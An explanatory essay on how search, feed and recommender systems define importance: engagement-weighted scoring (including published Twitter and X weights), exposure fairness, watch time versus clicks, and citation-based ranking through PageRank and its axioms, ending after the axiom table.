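# What ranking and recommender systems treat as important, and the values this assumes

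## What a ranking system does, and where judgements of importance enter

Ranking systems are programs that put items in order for people to look at. A search engine orders web pages in response to a query, a social media feed orders posts, a shop orders products, and a recruitment site orders job applicants. Recommender systems are ranking systems that need no query because they choose items for a person using records of what that person and others have done. These systems exist because there is far more to look at than anyone has time for, and they determine much of what people read, watch and buy.

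The people who build these systems usually want the most important items to come first. Nobody can measure importance directly, so they rank by something they can measure, such as clicks, links or ratings. Each measure depends on a view about what importance is and whose opinion counts.

### How an item reaches the top of a list

*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) describes the design that most large recommenders share. Moderation first removes items that break the platform's rules. A fast, rough filter then cuts the remaining pool, which may hold billions of items, to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates. A slower model scores each candidate, usually based on predictions of how the user will respond to it. Finally, the system compares the top-scoring items with one another and reorders them, for instance so that one author does not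 fill the screen.

The code that X (2026) published for its "For You" feed follows much the same pattern. It gathers posts from accounts the user follows, adds posts that a machine-learning model retrieves from other accounts, and ranks both sets together using a model derived from Grok, xAI's language model. The candidate filter discards far more posts than scoring does, although scoring gets most of the public attention, and a post the filter misses is never scored, however good it is.

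The score is a proxy for what the system is meant to achieve. Suppose the designers of a news app want to show people articles they will find worth reading. They cannot observe worth, so the app records how long people stay on each article and ranks by predicted reading time. Stray and colleagues point out that if older people read more slowly, reading time will overstate how satisfied they are. The proxy becomes even less accurate once people know that decisions depend on it, an effect called Goodhart's law. Teachers start teaching to the test when test scores determine which pupils move up, and a writer who knows that reading time determines rank has a reason to write longer articles.

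Such gaps are hard to notice, because researchers mostly test recommenders on the same sort of records they trained them on. Said, Pera and Ekstrand (2025) complain in *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong* that these tests give a model credit for finding items that people had already found, but none for finding a better item that nobody had shown them.

### What "important" can mean

A proxy can only be judged against a target, and "important" can refer to several targets. Suppose a nurse opens her phone. She would tap on a clip of a brawl at a football match, but the next lesson of the Portuguese course she keeps putting off matters more to her by her own judgement. A notice about lead in the town's water matters to the town, whether or not she feels like reading it. A trial that overturns a common treatment matters to medicine, even if only a few hundred specialists open it. Many would say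 that a famine in a country she will never visit matters regardless of who is interested.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt supplied the usual way of distinguishing the clip from the course. People have desires about their desires, as when an addict wants the drug and also wants to stop wanting it. Frankfurt (1982), in *The importance of what we care about*, went further and treated what to care about as a separate question from what to believe and how to behave. For Frankfurt, to care about something is to have a lasting investment in it, so that one gains or loses as it does well or badly, whereas a desire can pass in a minute.

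*Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) applies the idea of layered desires to social media and argues that feeds frustrate what users want on reflection, because clicks and viewing time are such weak evidence of it. This is plausible for the football clip but less so for a message from a sister, where what the nurse wants and what she cares about coincide and a click is decent evidence of both.

Frankfurt also held that caring about a thing is enough to make it important to the person who cares. But devotion can blind people to what is really important to them. Kahane, in *Importance, Value, and Causal Impact*, offers an account that does not depend on anyone's caring. A thing is important relative to some domain, such as the nurse's town or the field of medicine. How important it is depends on how much difference it makes to the intrinsic value in that domain (what is good or bad in itself,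 rather than as a means), compared with the other things there. A slip of the tongue that loses a client can be important to a career but trivial to a country. Because importance depends on this comparison, Ben Jonson would have been a far more important playwright, with exactly the same plays, if Shakespeare had died very young.

Kahane then argues that causal impact is neither sufficient nor necessary for importance. A device that let people shift the orbits of lifeless planets in distant galaxies would have immense reach, but using it would make nothing better or worse, so nothing important would have happened. And if the Earth holds everything of value in the universe, life here is as important as anything can be, even though it affects almost nothing beyond the planet.

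Kahane is writing about humanity's place in the cosmos, but the argument about the device also applies to a feed. A joke that ten million people pass on has had a large effect on what people looked at. On Kahane's view, its importance depends on the value of ten million brief laughs, which the number of shares does not determine. The account gives no way to measure that value. Designers who adopted it would first have to agree on what is valuable, which they can put off by using a proxy.

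Kahane's view that things merit attention in proportion to their importance bears on the design of ranking systems. In *On Keeping Things in Proportion*, Lovett and Riedener (2019) explore a related view, that how much it is fitting to care about a thing depends on its share of the world's total value. The arithmetic below will show that attention to items in a ranked list is not proportional to their importance, or to much else.

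### Four places where a value judgement enters

Gillespie (2014), in *The Relevance of Algorithms*, argues that relevance is itself a judgement. There is no independent measure of which results are most relevant, so engineers adjust the formula until the results look right to them or users seem satisfied. Gillespie advises looking for the human and institutional choices behind the calculation. Four such choices appear in nearly every system.

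Designers choose which signal to count, and a system that counts only clicks already favours the nurse's football clip. Most systems use behaviour because data on it is plentiful and easy to collect, but some also use direct judgements. Facebook has asked samples of users whether particular posts were worth their time, Stray and colleagues report, and the Swedish public broadcaster has its editors rate each story for importance and public service value.

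Judgements of importance also enter through the weights. Most feeds add up several predicted reactions, and in a simplified formula that Brown reproduces, one share is worth ten likes. An experiment can test whether ten is the right number only after someone has decided what a share indicates. Replacing hand-written rules with a trained model makes this choice harder to find but does not remove it. Preferences visible in earlier versions of X's code are now inside the model, according to Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, a comment by a German media research institute. The new model is still designed to seek likes and avoid blocks, as CGTN's *X open-sources feed algorithm, with AI-driven scoring at its core* (2026) reported, and people at X chose that aim.

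Designers also decide how to combine signals from different people. Data & Society's *When Algorithms Become Culture*, the announcement of a talk by Gillespie, distinguishes what is relevant to "you" from what trending lists show to be popular with "us". Even a list made for "you" depends on other people's behaviour, since most social feeds predict a user's reaction from how similar users reacted to similar posts. Designers have to decide whether a person who clicks five hundred times a day counts for more than a person who clicks twice, and what to show a minority whose tastes differ from the majority's.

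Readers look at the top of a list far more than at the bottom, so a list can turn a tiny difference in score into a large difference in attention. The remaining judgement is the designer's decision whether to allow this. It is easy to miss because the effect looks like a mere fact about how people read. Under the standard theory of ranking, the designer should allow it.

### The probability ranking principle

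Under the probability ranking principle, a system serves its users best when it lists documents in decreasing order of their probability of being relevant, given the data available. The proof is short. Let v(k) be the attention that position k receives, which falls as k grows, and let u(d) be the probability that document d is relevant. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, write the utility of a ranking, meaning its benefit to users, as attention times relevance, summed over all documents:

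U = Σ v(rank of d) × u(d)

When the item at position k is less relevant than the item at position k+1, swapping them changes U by (v(k) − v(k+1)) × (the higher relevance − the lower), which is never negative. Repeating such swaps until no such pair is left puts the list in order of relevance.

Robertson (1977), in *The Probability Ranking Principle in IR*, showed that the principle holds only under certain assumptions, mainly that each document's relevance is independent of the others, so that reading one document does not change how useful the next one is. Two copies of the same report violate this assumption, because the second is as likely to be relevant as the first but is useless to anyone who has read the first. Robertson and Zaragoza (2009), in *The Probabilistic Relevance Framework*, state a further assumption, that a document is either relevant or not, and concede that this too is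 arguable. Robertson and Belkin (1978), in *Ranking in Principle*, had already concluded that ranking by degree of relevance and ranking by probability of relevance are different rules, and that no single principle could replace both.

Robertson and Zaragoza call the principle safe for an individual user, but it can fail when the probabilities describe a population, and this is its most consequential limit. Suppose a hundred people search for "jaguar", sixty looking for the car and forty for the animal. Every good page about the car then has a 0.6 probability of being relevant, and every good page about the animal has a 0.4 probability. The principle fills the first screen with pages about the car, so forty people find nothing they want there. Putting one page about the animal in second place would have helped them and made little difference to the other sixty.

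### From position to attention

Even when its assumptions hold, the principle accounts only for the people searching. In an example with six items, three have a relevance of 0.51 and three have 0.50, and attention at rank r is 1/log₂(1+r), a curve researchers commonly use to evaluate search engines.

| Rank | Relevance | Attention | Share of all attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 30% |
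| 2 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 19% |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 15% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 13% |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 12% |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 11% |

The first three items receive about 64% of the attention because of a gap of 0.01. Even when the items at ranks 1 and 3 are equally relevant, the first gets twice as much attention as the third. The exact figures depend on the attention curve, which is a convention. *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking* (2019) defines the actual attention a position receives as the fraction of users who examine it. Researchers measure this fraction with eye-tracking or estimate it by swapping items between positions.

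Singh and Joachims make the same point with job applicants. Three men have relevance scores of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and three women have scores of 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. A score of 0.77 means that 77% of employers find the applicant relevant. Sorting by relevance ranks all the men ahead of the women, who get 36% of the attention according to the curve above. Singh and Joachims note that the gap of 0.03 in average relevance could come from 3% of employers being biased.

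Their answer is that the items have claims of their own. What a ranking hands out is exposure, on which an applicant's chance of an interview or a writer's chance of being read depends. So a system should first fix a fair way of sharing exposure and then find the ranking that is best for users among those that respect it. *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations* (2021) sets out two candidate rules. One gives every group the same average exposure. The other makes exposure proportional to relevance, so that for groups A and B

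exposure(A) / relevance(A) = exposure(B) / relevance(B)

No single list can divide attention so finely, but a system can show different orders to different visitors. In the six-item case, the proportional rule gives the better trio 50.5% of the attention. To achieve this, the system would put that trio on top for about 52% of visitors and the other trio on top for the rest, shuffling the order within each trio. Users would lose about 0.3% of the utility.

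Users lose little from that, which is a strong argument for the rule when scores are close. The argument weakens as the gap widens. With relevance of 0.9 and 0.3, giving both trios equal exposure would make the ranking about 13% less useful to users. The proportional rule has a different problem with a gap this wide. On this curve, the top three places never draw more than about 1.8 times the attention of the bottom three, so no ordering can give a trio that is three times as relevant three times the attention. *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking* illustrates this with one fully relevant document among many that are barely relevant. Sorting by relevance therefore gives the more relevant items more than a proportional share of attention when their lead is narrow, and less when it is wide.

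A deeper objection is that merit still means relevance as users or employers judge it. If 3% of employers are biased, the proportional rule reduces the effect of their bias on exposure but leaves the bias in the scores.

Most of those scores come from four proxies. Attention, measured by clicks, replies and viewing time, is the main basis for ranking in most social feeds. Endorsement by links and citations is the basis of PageRank, Google's original ranking score. Similarity to a query or to past choices determines much of what enters the pool of candidates. The preferences of paid raters, or of models trained to imitate them, shape the answers of AI assistants. Critics have proposed replacing these proxies with users' own statements of what matters to them, or with public standards that apply regardless of what a particular user wants.

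## The view that attention shows what matters to people

People who build feeds that rank by predicted engagement usually do so partly because they believe that what users choose to read, answer and share is the best available evidence of what matters to them. In their view, a feed that predicts those choices well serves its users.

### The case for counting what people do

Suppose a man is due for knee surgery. For two weeks he opens every article about recovery times and skips the football news he normally reads. No survey has asked him about knees, and he might not have thought to mention them. His clicks are still good evidence of what matters to him, because each one took a little time he could have spent on something else. A feed that responds to this revealed preference will show him more about knees now, and more football once he goes back to it.

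Platforms can instead ask people what they want, as Facebook has done, but people's answers differ from their clicks less than one might expect. Cunningham (2023) reports in *Ranking by Engagement* that, in his experience, the answers to most such survey questions correlate closely with engagement, and that people often rate misinformation as informative.

Ranking by engagement also spares a company from deciding what is good for its users. An editor who demotes celebrity gossip has to explain why her judgement should override the users' own. According to Cunningham, engineers often argue that users reveal their preferences by engaging, so it is paternalistic to score quality. The argument is stronger for a company with users in dozens of countries, since any standard of quality it picks will look partisan to some of them. In 2016 critics attacked Facebook for letting staff judge which topics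 were "trending", and the company then replaced many projects that relied on human judgement with automatic systems. By 2020 it was telling News Feed engineers to avoid words like "trust" and "quality" and to talk only about user preferences.

Bestseller lists and box-office charts also rank by popularity, and few people object to them. But a purchase is better evidence of what matters to people than a click, because a book costs money and takes hours to read, while a click takes a second. Platforms make up for the weaker evidence by collecting much more of it. Cunningham writes that the best predictors of whether someone will engage with an item are often that person's engagement rate with similar items and other people's engagement rate with this one. A platform can collect both without anyone having to read the item, and no panel of raters could read new posts as fast as they appear.

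Inside companies, the most influential argument for ranking feeds by engagement is that it keeps users. Cunningham writes that platforms rank mainly by predicted engagement, and that they do so because it raises retention. He says that in experiments, engagement-ranked feeds typically have 1–9% more daily active users in the long run than unranked ones, and their users spend 10–99% more time on the service. These are rough ranges. Cunningham cites no published experiment for the increase in daily users, and the Facebook tests he lists did not report that measure. Twitter made a similar claim in a 2019 post on the blog of TensorFlow, a Google machine-learning library. It wrote that its metrics and user surveys both showed that people were more satisfied when the best tweets came first, and that they were more likely to return.

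Cunningham believes that companies would trade a lot of engagement for more retention, and that they give their teams engagement targets mainly because engagement is easier to measure. If so, engagement is a proxy for retention, and retention is a proxy for whatever makes a service worth coming back to.

Netflix has published an estimate of how much its recommender increases viewing. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) fitted a model of viewing choices to data on two million users and the roughly 7,000 titles available in the United States, then used it to simulate other recommenders. In the simulations, viewing fell by 16% with random recommendations, 12% with recommendations based on popularity, and 4% with the type of algorithm Netflix used a decade earlier.

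They also asked why people are so much more likely to watch a title recommended to them than an average user is to watch it without a recommendation. About 51% of the gap arises because the people who get the recommendation were already more interested in the title. Another 42% arises because a recommendation influences them more than it would influence other people, and only 7% is the effect that a recommendation has on anyone. This is some evidence that people don't simply watch whatever is put in front of them, though recommending a title to an average user still triples the chance that they watch it.

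The 4%, 12% and 16% figures are simulated, but Zielnicki and colleagues checked the model against an experiment that randomly made some categories more or less prominent. Its predictions of what people would switch to had a correlation of 0.86 with what they actually switched to. All but one of the researchers worked at Netflix. They measured viewing, and they decline to make precise claims about how much the recommendations are worth to users.

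### The formula and its weights

To rank by engagement, a system predicts how likely a user is to take each of several actions on a post, multiplies each probability by a weight, and adds up the results:

score = Σ weight of action × predicted probability of that action

Twitter released its recommendation code on 31 March 2023 and published its weights separately. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* that no major social media platform had published such a formula before. The weights were not in the code itself, because engineers adjust them too often. The model predicted 15 kinds of engagement for every tweet, according to *Engagement Weight Calculator*, an online guide to the formula. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists the weights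 after an early revision, including these:

| Predicted action | Weight | Value in likes |
|---|---|---|
| Watching at least half of a video | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| Like | 0.5 | 1 |
| Retweet | 1 | 2 |
| Clicking through to a profile | 12 | 24 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 27 |
| Reply that the tweet's author engages with | 75 | 150 |

Suppose a user might see either a friend's holiday photo or a complaint about a new parking charge. The model gives the photo a 0.10 chance of a like and a 0.01 chance of a reply. It gives the complaint a 0.03 chance of a like and a 0.04 chance of a reply. If likes and replies both had a weight of 1, the photo would come first, with 0.11 against 0.07. With Twitter's weights the order reverses:

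photo: 0.5 × 0.10 + 13.5 × 0.01 = 0.185

complaint: 0.5 × 0.03 + 13.5 × 0.04 = 0.555

The complaint ranks first whenever a reply is worth more than about 2.3 likes. The predictions about this user are the same either way, so the order depends entirely on a number that someone at Twitter chose. The company also changed such numbers quickly. NYU CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* valued a reply at 27 retweets, apparently using the table from before the revision, so the revision seems to have halved the value of a reply.

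The high weight on replies more likely reflects their usefulness to other people than the replier's own interest, since it is hard to believe that someone who replies is 27 times as interested as someone who taps the heart. Cunningham points out that when one user likes or comments, the platform becomes more valuable to the others, so companies will accept slightly lower retention among the users in an experiment in return for more engagement. A reply gives the author a reason to come back, and may bring both people back if the author engages with it. Weights like these therefore reward posts not only for matching what each person's own choices favour, but also for getting users to produce something the platform needs.

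Twitter multiplied the ranking scores of tweets from paying subscribers by two to four, but Narayanan warned against concluding that two to four times as many people saw them. A tweet's reach depends on how people react once they see it, because their reactions change the system's later predictions.

### How X ranks posts in 2026

X, formerly Twitter, still adds up weighted predictions. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported that X released new code on 20 January 2026 and that its owner, Elon Musk, promised a new release every four weeks. The engineers wrote in the documentation, xAI's *x algorithm*, that they had removed every hand-engineered feature and most of the hand-written rules, leaving the predictions to the Grok-based model. Researchers told Engadget, in *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), that the release did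 not offer the kind of transparency they needed.

X's next big disclosure, on 13 August, added the weights it was actually using. Copying a post's link counted 40 times as much as a like, according to *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a report on a Russian security news site. The weights have kept changing. After 24 November, Mick, an X user who reads each release with the help of the AI model Claude, listed newer ones in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*. In that list, a like earns 0.708 points, a bookmark earns nothing, and a copied link earns 20 points, about 28 times as much as a like.

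The largest weights are negative. Mick lists −55.72 for a tap on "not interested", −58.8 for muting the author, −31.2 for blocking and −234 for reporting the post. These also multiply predictions, so a post loses points when the model expects a bad reaction, even if none follows. A 1% chance of "not interested" cancels out a 79% chance of a like. The "not interested" penalty has grown by 29% since August.

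In October 2026 Musk announced two changes to X's algorithm. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reported that X would rely less on likes, reposts and replies. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) described models in development that would better predict how long people view a post and whether they finish reading it, but said the effect on feeds was uncertain. Mick's later list suggests that the effect may still be small. Opening a post and staying for ten seconds earned 0.385 points, about half as much as a like, and the formula included a score for finishing a video but gave it a weight of zero.

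Whether this is an improvement depends on which kind of time X counts. In 2023 Narayanan thought it was good that Twitter apparently did not predict whether users would pause over a tweet while scrolling, because people pause at trashy content they would never like or share, much as drivers slow down to look at a crash. Finishing a long post takes more commitment than pausing at one, but a model that rewards any time spent looking will reward both.

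### What the formula takes for granted

The formula counts what people do, regardless of why they do it. A reply that reads "thank you, this helped my mother" adds as much to the score as one that reads "you should be ashamed". Leibniz-HBI notes that emotional and insulting posts quickly draw reactions of every kind, from agreement to outrage, and that X's model treats posts that draw many reactions as potentially interesting to others. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports a study in which X's feed wrongly treated outrage as interest. X's penalties correct for this only when the model predicts that people will use the "not interested", mute, block or report buttons, and a 

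predicted furious reply raises the score instead.

A defender of engagement can answer that people get angry about things that matter to them. Someone who writes three furious replies about a library closing does care about the library, and a feed that hid the subject would serve her badly. But her replies don't mean she wants ten more posts written to make her furious, and a formula that records only replies cannot distinguish caring about the subject from wanting such posts.

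Engagement also reflects what people want in the moment more than what they later wish they had done. A person who watches clips until two in the morning leaves hundreds of records of wanting to watch, but usually none of regretting it the next day. Cunningham argues that engagement measures immediate reactions, which is fine for jokes and pictures because people can judge them on the spot, but not for factual claims, because people can't immediately see whether they are true. He compares ranking such claims by engagement to selling apples by looks alone, which would fill the shops with beautiful apples that taste of nothing. Retention reflects some of the later regret, since people who regret their evenings may eventually stop coming back. But it is an imprecise measure, because leaving a service also means leaving the friends who use it.

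Frequent users also count for more. Unless the designers correct for it, someone who clicks five hundred times a day supplies 250 times as many examples of what people like as someone who clicks twice. The heavy user's clicks also affect an item's engagement rate, which shapes what the light user sees. A company that tests changes by total clicks gives the heavy user 250 times the influence. Testing by daily active users counts each of them once a day, but neither measure includes people who have already left.

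### From clicks to watch time

In 2012 YouTube switched the systems that help people find videos from maximizing views to maximizing watch time. In a post that Cunningham quotes, the company explained that maximizing views had rewarded videos that attracted clicks, for example with suggestive thumbnails, over videos that kept people watching. Cunningham writes that after the switch, clicks fell in the short term but retention rose in the long term.

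YouTube's engineers later described the target as roughly a video's expected watch time per showing. Suppose 10% of people click on one video and watch for an average of one minute, while 4% click on another and watch for an average of eight. Ranking by clicks puts the first video on top, but ranking by watch time favors the second, which averages 0.32 minutes per showing compared with 0.10 for the first.

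YouTube's switch from clicks to watch time changed what it was measuring. A click is evidence of what a person expected from a title and a picture, while watch time is evidence of how the person responded to the video itself. By switching, YouTube decided to give that response priority over the click. The decision is easy to defend, since few people would choose to be fooled by a thumbnail, but it was a judgement about which of a person's choices deserves respect.

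The new measure had its own bias, toward longer videos. A viewer who wants to fix a dripping tap may get everything she needs from a ninety-second video, but by watch time, that video is worth a tenth as much as a fifteen-minute one that doesn't help her fix it. The rise in retention shows that the change was good for YouTube and suggests that viewers were better off on the whole, but it doesn't show that watch time measures what a video was worth to them.

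### Low-quality content and the platforms' reply

Cunningham's third observation is that engagement is negatively related to quality. He uses "quality" to mean checkable properties, such as whether a headline is misleading or a source is trustworthy. He cites a report that misinformation made up half of the most-seen Facebook posts about the US election in the summer of 2016. He also cites an analysis of the lists of most-viewed posts that Facebook has published since 2021. Each quarter, 60–80% of those posts failed a basic check, for instance because the account that posted them was anonymous or had copied its material.

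Such lists cover only the extreme top of the feed. Cunningham raises a further problem with correlations between engagement and quality. Suppose the two are unrelated among all posts, but the ranking penalizes low quality. A poor post then reaches users only if it is unusually engaging, while a good one can reach them with less engagement. Among the posts people see, the poor ones will be more engaging on average. Some of the evidence that engaging posts tend to be low quality may therefore be a side effect of platforms' attempts to demote low-quality posts.

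A small model by Cunningham still gives good reason to expect the problem. Honest publishers choose their most appealing headlines from the true ones, while dishonest publishers choose from all possible headlines. Readers gain from a click in proportion to the headline's appeal, s, if the publisher is honest, and gain nothing otherwise. Readers learn to distrust headlines that sound too good, so dishonest publishers spread their headlines out until every level of appeal above some threshold k draws the same rate of clicks. Above k, the share of headlines at appeal s that are honest is then k/s. If k is 2, half the headlines with an appeal of 4 are honest, and a quarter of those with an appeal of 8. All the false headlines are among the most-clicked ones, which all draw clicks at the same rate, so the platform needs information other than click rates to tell which of them are true.

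Defenders reply that platforms already look beyond engagement. Brown quotes a guide to recommenders that says "no real platform optimizes solely for engagement". The simplified formula that counts a share as ten likes also subtracts 10 times the probability that a post is clickbait and 7 times the probability that it is low-quality news, so a 5% chance of clickbait cancels a 5% chance of a share. Facebook demotes, among other things, posts in which people beg for reactions and headlines that withhold or exaggerate information. Cunningham writes that in most cases experiments confirmed that such demotions raised long-run retention. X seems to be moving the same way, although it has removed most of its hand-written rules. Mick reports that in November it added labels for posts that bait people into replying, sharing or clicking, and that, according to the documentation, labelled posts earn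 no points for the baited reactions. Mick could not confirm that this scoring change was switched on.

Cunningham also works out how much weight quality should get if retention is the goal. Let e and q be a post's predicted engagement and quality, both measured in standard deviations from the average. If ρₑ and ρ_q are their correlations with the post's effect on retention, and γ is the correlation between the two, the best estimate of that effect is

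[(ρₑ − γρ_q) × e + (ρ_q − γρₑ) × q] / (1 − γ²)

Suppose engagement has a correlation of 0.3 with the effect on retention, quality has a correlation of only 0.1 with it, and engagement and quality are correlated at −0.2. Quality should then get half as much weight as engagement. Even if quality's correlation with the effect on retention were zero, it should still get a fifth as much weight, since it would look useless only because better posts tend to be less engaging. A company that cares only about keeping its users should therefore still give weight to quality.

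This is a good reply to the charge about clickbait, and an anti-paternalist can accept it. A company that demotes misleading headlines and then checks whether people come back more often is still letting its users decide, through their behavior over months instead of seconds. But Cunningham says that platforms have been slow to act on it, partly because judging quality, unlike predicting engagement, is not a well-defined technical problem.

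The reply does not work for what Cunningham calls sensitive content, such as nudity, abuse, hate speech and hyper-partisan politics. He observes that this content is often engaging and good for retention, so platforms often lose users when they reduce it. He also observes that users are often fairly positive about it when asked, and that platforms want less of it but do not want to be seen removing it. If long-run attention were the standard, most of this content would keep the rank the formula gives it. Companies demote it anyway, partly from a sense of moral duty and partly because it causes trouble with advertisers, regulators and the press.

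Platforms are seldom open about the value judgments in their rankings. Cunningham describes platforms demoting certain patterns of sharing because they go along with hate speech or misinformation, although targeting the content itself would be more accurate. He also describes platforms testing several wordings of a survey question and choosing the one whose answers best match the company's own measures of quality and sensitivity. The company can then say it is following its users' preferences, even though it chose the wording to get the answers it wanted.

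## The view that links and citations show what matters

People who link to a page or cite a paper have at least had the chance to read it first. Readers click on a headline before they have read the article, so clicks alone can't distinguish a true headline from an equally tempting false one. Scholars were counting citations long before anyone could count clicks, and Google's founders built a search engine on the same idea.

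### From citation indexes to PageRank

Citation indexes began as a way to find documents, including critical ones. Since 1873 American lawyers have used Shepard's Citations, which lists under each court case the later decisions that affected it. Garfield (1955), in *Citation Indexes for Science*, proposed a similar index for scientists, mainly because researchers kept citing fraudulent or obsolete data without knowing that someone had criticized it. Before relying on a paper, a researcher could look up the later papers that cited it and find any that criticized it.

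Garfield also saw that the index could measure influence. As a trial, he searched more than 500 articles from one journal for references to Hans Selye's paper on how the body adapts to stress, and found 23. He wrote that such a list would help a historian judge a paper's "impact factor". But many of the references were too general for a reader to learn anything from them, and several articles listed Selye's paper without mentioning it in their text.

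Garfield later turned the impact factor into a score for journals: the average number of citations in a given year to the articles a journal published in the two years before. Bensman (2013), in *Eugene Garfield, Francis Narin, and PageRank*, follows the idea from there to Google. In 1976 Gabriel Pinski and Francis Narin objected that the impact factor gives a citation from an obscure journal as much weight as one from a leading journal. They proposed that a journal is influential if other influential journals cite it. Franceschet (2010), in *PageRank*, writes their definition as

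influence of journal j = Σ (influence of journal i × citations from i to j) / references given by j

where the sum runs over all journals i. The definition is circular, since each journal's influence depends on the influence of others, but it amounts to a set of equations that a computer can solve together. Sociologists had used similar equations to measure people's status since 1949.

After solving their equations, Pinski and Narin still had to choose which measure of influence to report. *Physical Review Letters* scored 3.42 per reference, and *Reviews of Modern Physics* scored 2.10. *Reviews* led per article, with 245.8 to 38.1 for *Letters*, because review articles have very long reference lists. *Letters* was far ahead in total influence because it had published 897 articles and *Reviews* only 18. Bensman thinks that Pinski and Narin badly underrated review journals, which Garfield saw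 as the place where a science sets out what it accepts. Both sides accept the citation data, so it cannot settle the dispute.

Brin and Page (1998), in *The anatomy of a large-scale hypertextual Web search engine*, applied the idea to the web. Most search engines then matched the words in a query to the words on each page and returned a lot of junk. For the query "Bill Clinton", one major engine returned a page containing only his picture and a three-word insult. Human-edited directories such as Yahoo were better, but Brin and Page considered them subjective, expensive and slow to improve. They called PageRank an objective measure of a page's citation importance that "corresponds well with people's subjective idea of importance".

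*The PageRank Citation Ranking*, a 1998 report on the method, gives a more careful account. It describes the importance of a page as "an inherently subjective matter" that depends on the reader's interests, knowledge and attitudes, and claims objectivity only for judgements of relative importance. It also describes PageRank as a measure of the human interest and attention devoted to pages. By that description, PageRank closely resembles ranking by engagement, but it measures the attention of people who write web pages rather than those who read them.

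### The case for counting links

Suppose a kidney specialist is writing a review article with room for eighty references. She knows the field, and her colleagues will notice if she chooses badly. Each reference is therefore better evidence of what matters in kidney medicine than a click, since the person clicking may know nothing about kidneys and loses only a second by choosing badly. Brin and Page made a similar argument about the web. They wrote that a page with even one link from Yahoo's homepage was generally worth looking at, because Yahoo would be unlikely to link to something poor or broken.

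Links are also harder to fake than the words on a page. In the 1990s many website owners stuffed their pages with popular search terms, sometimes in hidden text, to rank higher in search engines that matched words. Deepak P, Steinhoff and Simoes (2024) severely criticize ranking by links in *On the Political Economy of Link-based Web Search*, but they grant that a website owner cannot create links from important pages in the same way, because the owners of those pages have to add them.

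Some evidence suggests that citations pick out work that experts respect. Bensman describes a study in which Garfield and a colleague, Irv Sher, looked up the scientists who won Nobel Prizes in 1962 and 1963 in the citation index for 1961. Before the prizes could have drawn attention to them, the winners had about 30 times as many citations each as the average cited author.

A 1981 assessment of American doctoral programmes allows a harder test than comparison with the average author. It compared academics' ratings of each programme with the number of articles the programme had produced, both as a plain count and weighted by the influence of the journals, using Narin's method. The weighted count agreed better with the ratings in five of the six fields. The correlation rose from 0.75 to 0.83 in mathematics, but only from 0.85 to 0.86 in physics, and it fell from 0.70 to 0.67 in statistics.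 Since the plain count did nearly as well overall, the raters may have been responding largely to how much each programme published.

Weighting can make a much bigger difference to single papers. In *Promise and Pitfalls of Extending Google's PageRank Algorithm to Citation Networks*, Maslov and Redner (2009) describe running PageRank with colleagues on 353,268 articles from the journals of the American Physical Society. A 1929 paper by John Slater ranked 1,853rd by citation count, with only 114 citations from those journals, but ninth by PageRank. Slater had introduced a way of writing the quantum state of many particles that became so common that physicists stopped citing him for it. His paper still ranked high because PageRank gives more weight to citations from influential papers and from papers with short reference lists.

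### How PageRank turns links into a score

A page's PageRank has two parts: a small amount that every page receives, and the contributions of the pages that link to it. In the form Franceschet gives,

score(p) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ score(q)/links(q)

Here N is the number of pages, the sum runs over every page q that links to p, and links(q) is the number of links on page q. Brin and Page usually set d, the damping factor, to 0.85. Their formula has 1 − d instead of (1 − d)/N, which makes every score N times as large but leaves the order unchanged.

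They explained the formula with a "random surfer" who clicks links at random but sometimes gets bored and jumps to a random page. With d at 0.85, the surfer follows a link 85% of the time and jumps the other 15%. A page's score is the share of visits it would get if this went on forever.

Take a web of three pages, where A links to B and C, B links to C, and C links to A. The fixed amount is 0.15/3 = 0.05, so the equations and their solution are

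A = 0.05 + 0.85 × C = 0.388

B = 0.05 + 0.85 × A/2 = 0.215

C = 0.05 + 0.85 × (A/2 + B) = 0.397

A computer can find these numbers by giving each page a score of one third and then applying the equations repeatedly. The first round gives A 0.333, B 0.192 and C 0.475, and the scores settle over later rounds.

Pages A and B each have one incoming link, yet A scores almost twice as much. A's link comes from C, the highest-scoring page, which links only to A and so passes it the full share. B's link comes from A, which scores nearly as high as C but divides the score it passes on between two links. Most of the gap therefore comes from this division. Franceschet finds it reasonable that endorsements from pages with few links should be worth more. But this also means that a librarian who lists two hundred useful sites helps each of them very little, even if she checked every one.

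### What one has to accept to accept PageRank

In *Ranking Systems*, Altman and Tennenholtz (2005) treated the web as an election in which every page is both a voter and a candidate. They proved that PageRank is the only ranking rule that satisfies five axioms, so using PageRank means accepting those five principles. Their theorem is about the order of pages, not their scores. It applies to the version of PageRank without random jumps, on webs where a person can get from any page to any other by following links.

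| Axiom | What it requires | What this assumes about importance |
|---|---|---|
| Isomorphism | Renaming the pages changes nothing. | Only the pattern of links counts, whoever wrote the pages and whatever is on them. |
| Self edge | A page that adds a link to itself moves ahead of any page it was level with, and the order of the others stays the same. | Endorsing oneself counts. |
| Vote by committee | A page may link to a set of new pages that all link to its old targets, instead of linking to the targets directly, and the order of the original pages stays the same. | A page has a fixed amount of influence to give, however many intermediaries it uses. |
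| Collapsing | If two pages have the same outgoing links, and no page links to both, merging them leaves the order of the others unchanged. | Support adds up, and agreement between separate pages earns nothing extra. |
| Proxy | If several equally ranked pages link only to one page, and it links to the same number of others, removing it and joining the two groups one to one leaves the order of the rest unchanged. | A page passes on what it receives in equal shares and adds no judgement of its own. |

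Anyone who accepts all five has to accept PageRank's order, so a critic of that order must reject at least one of them.

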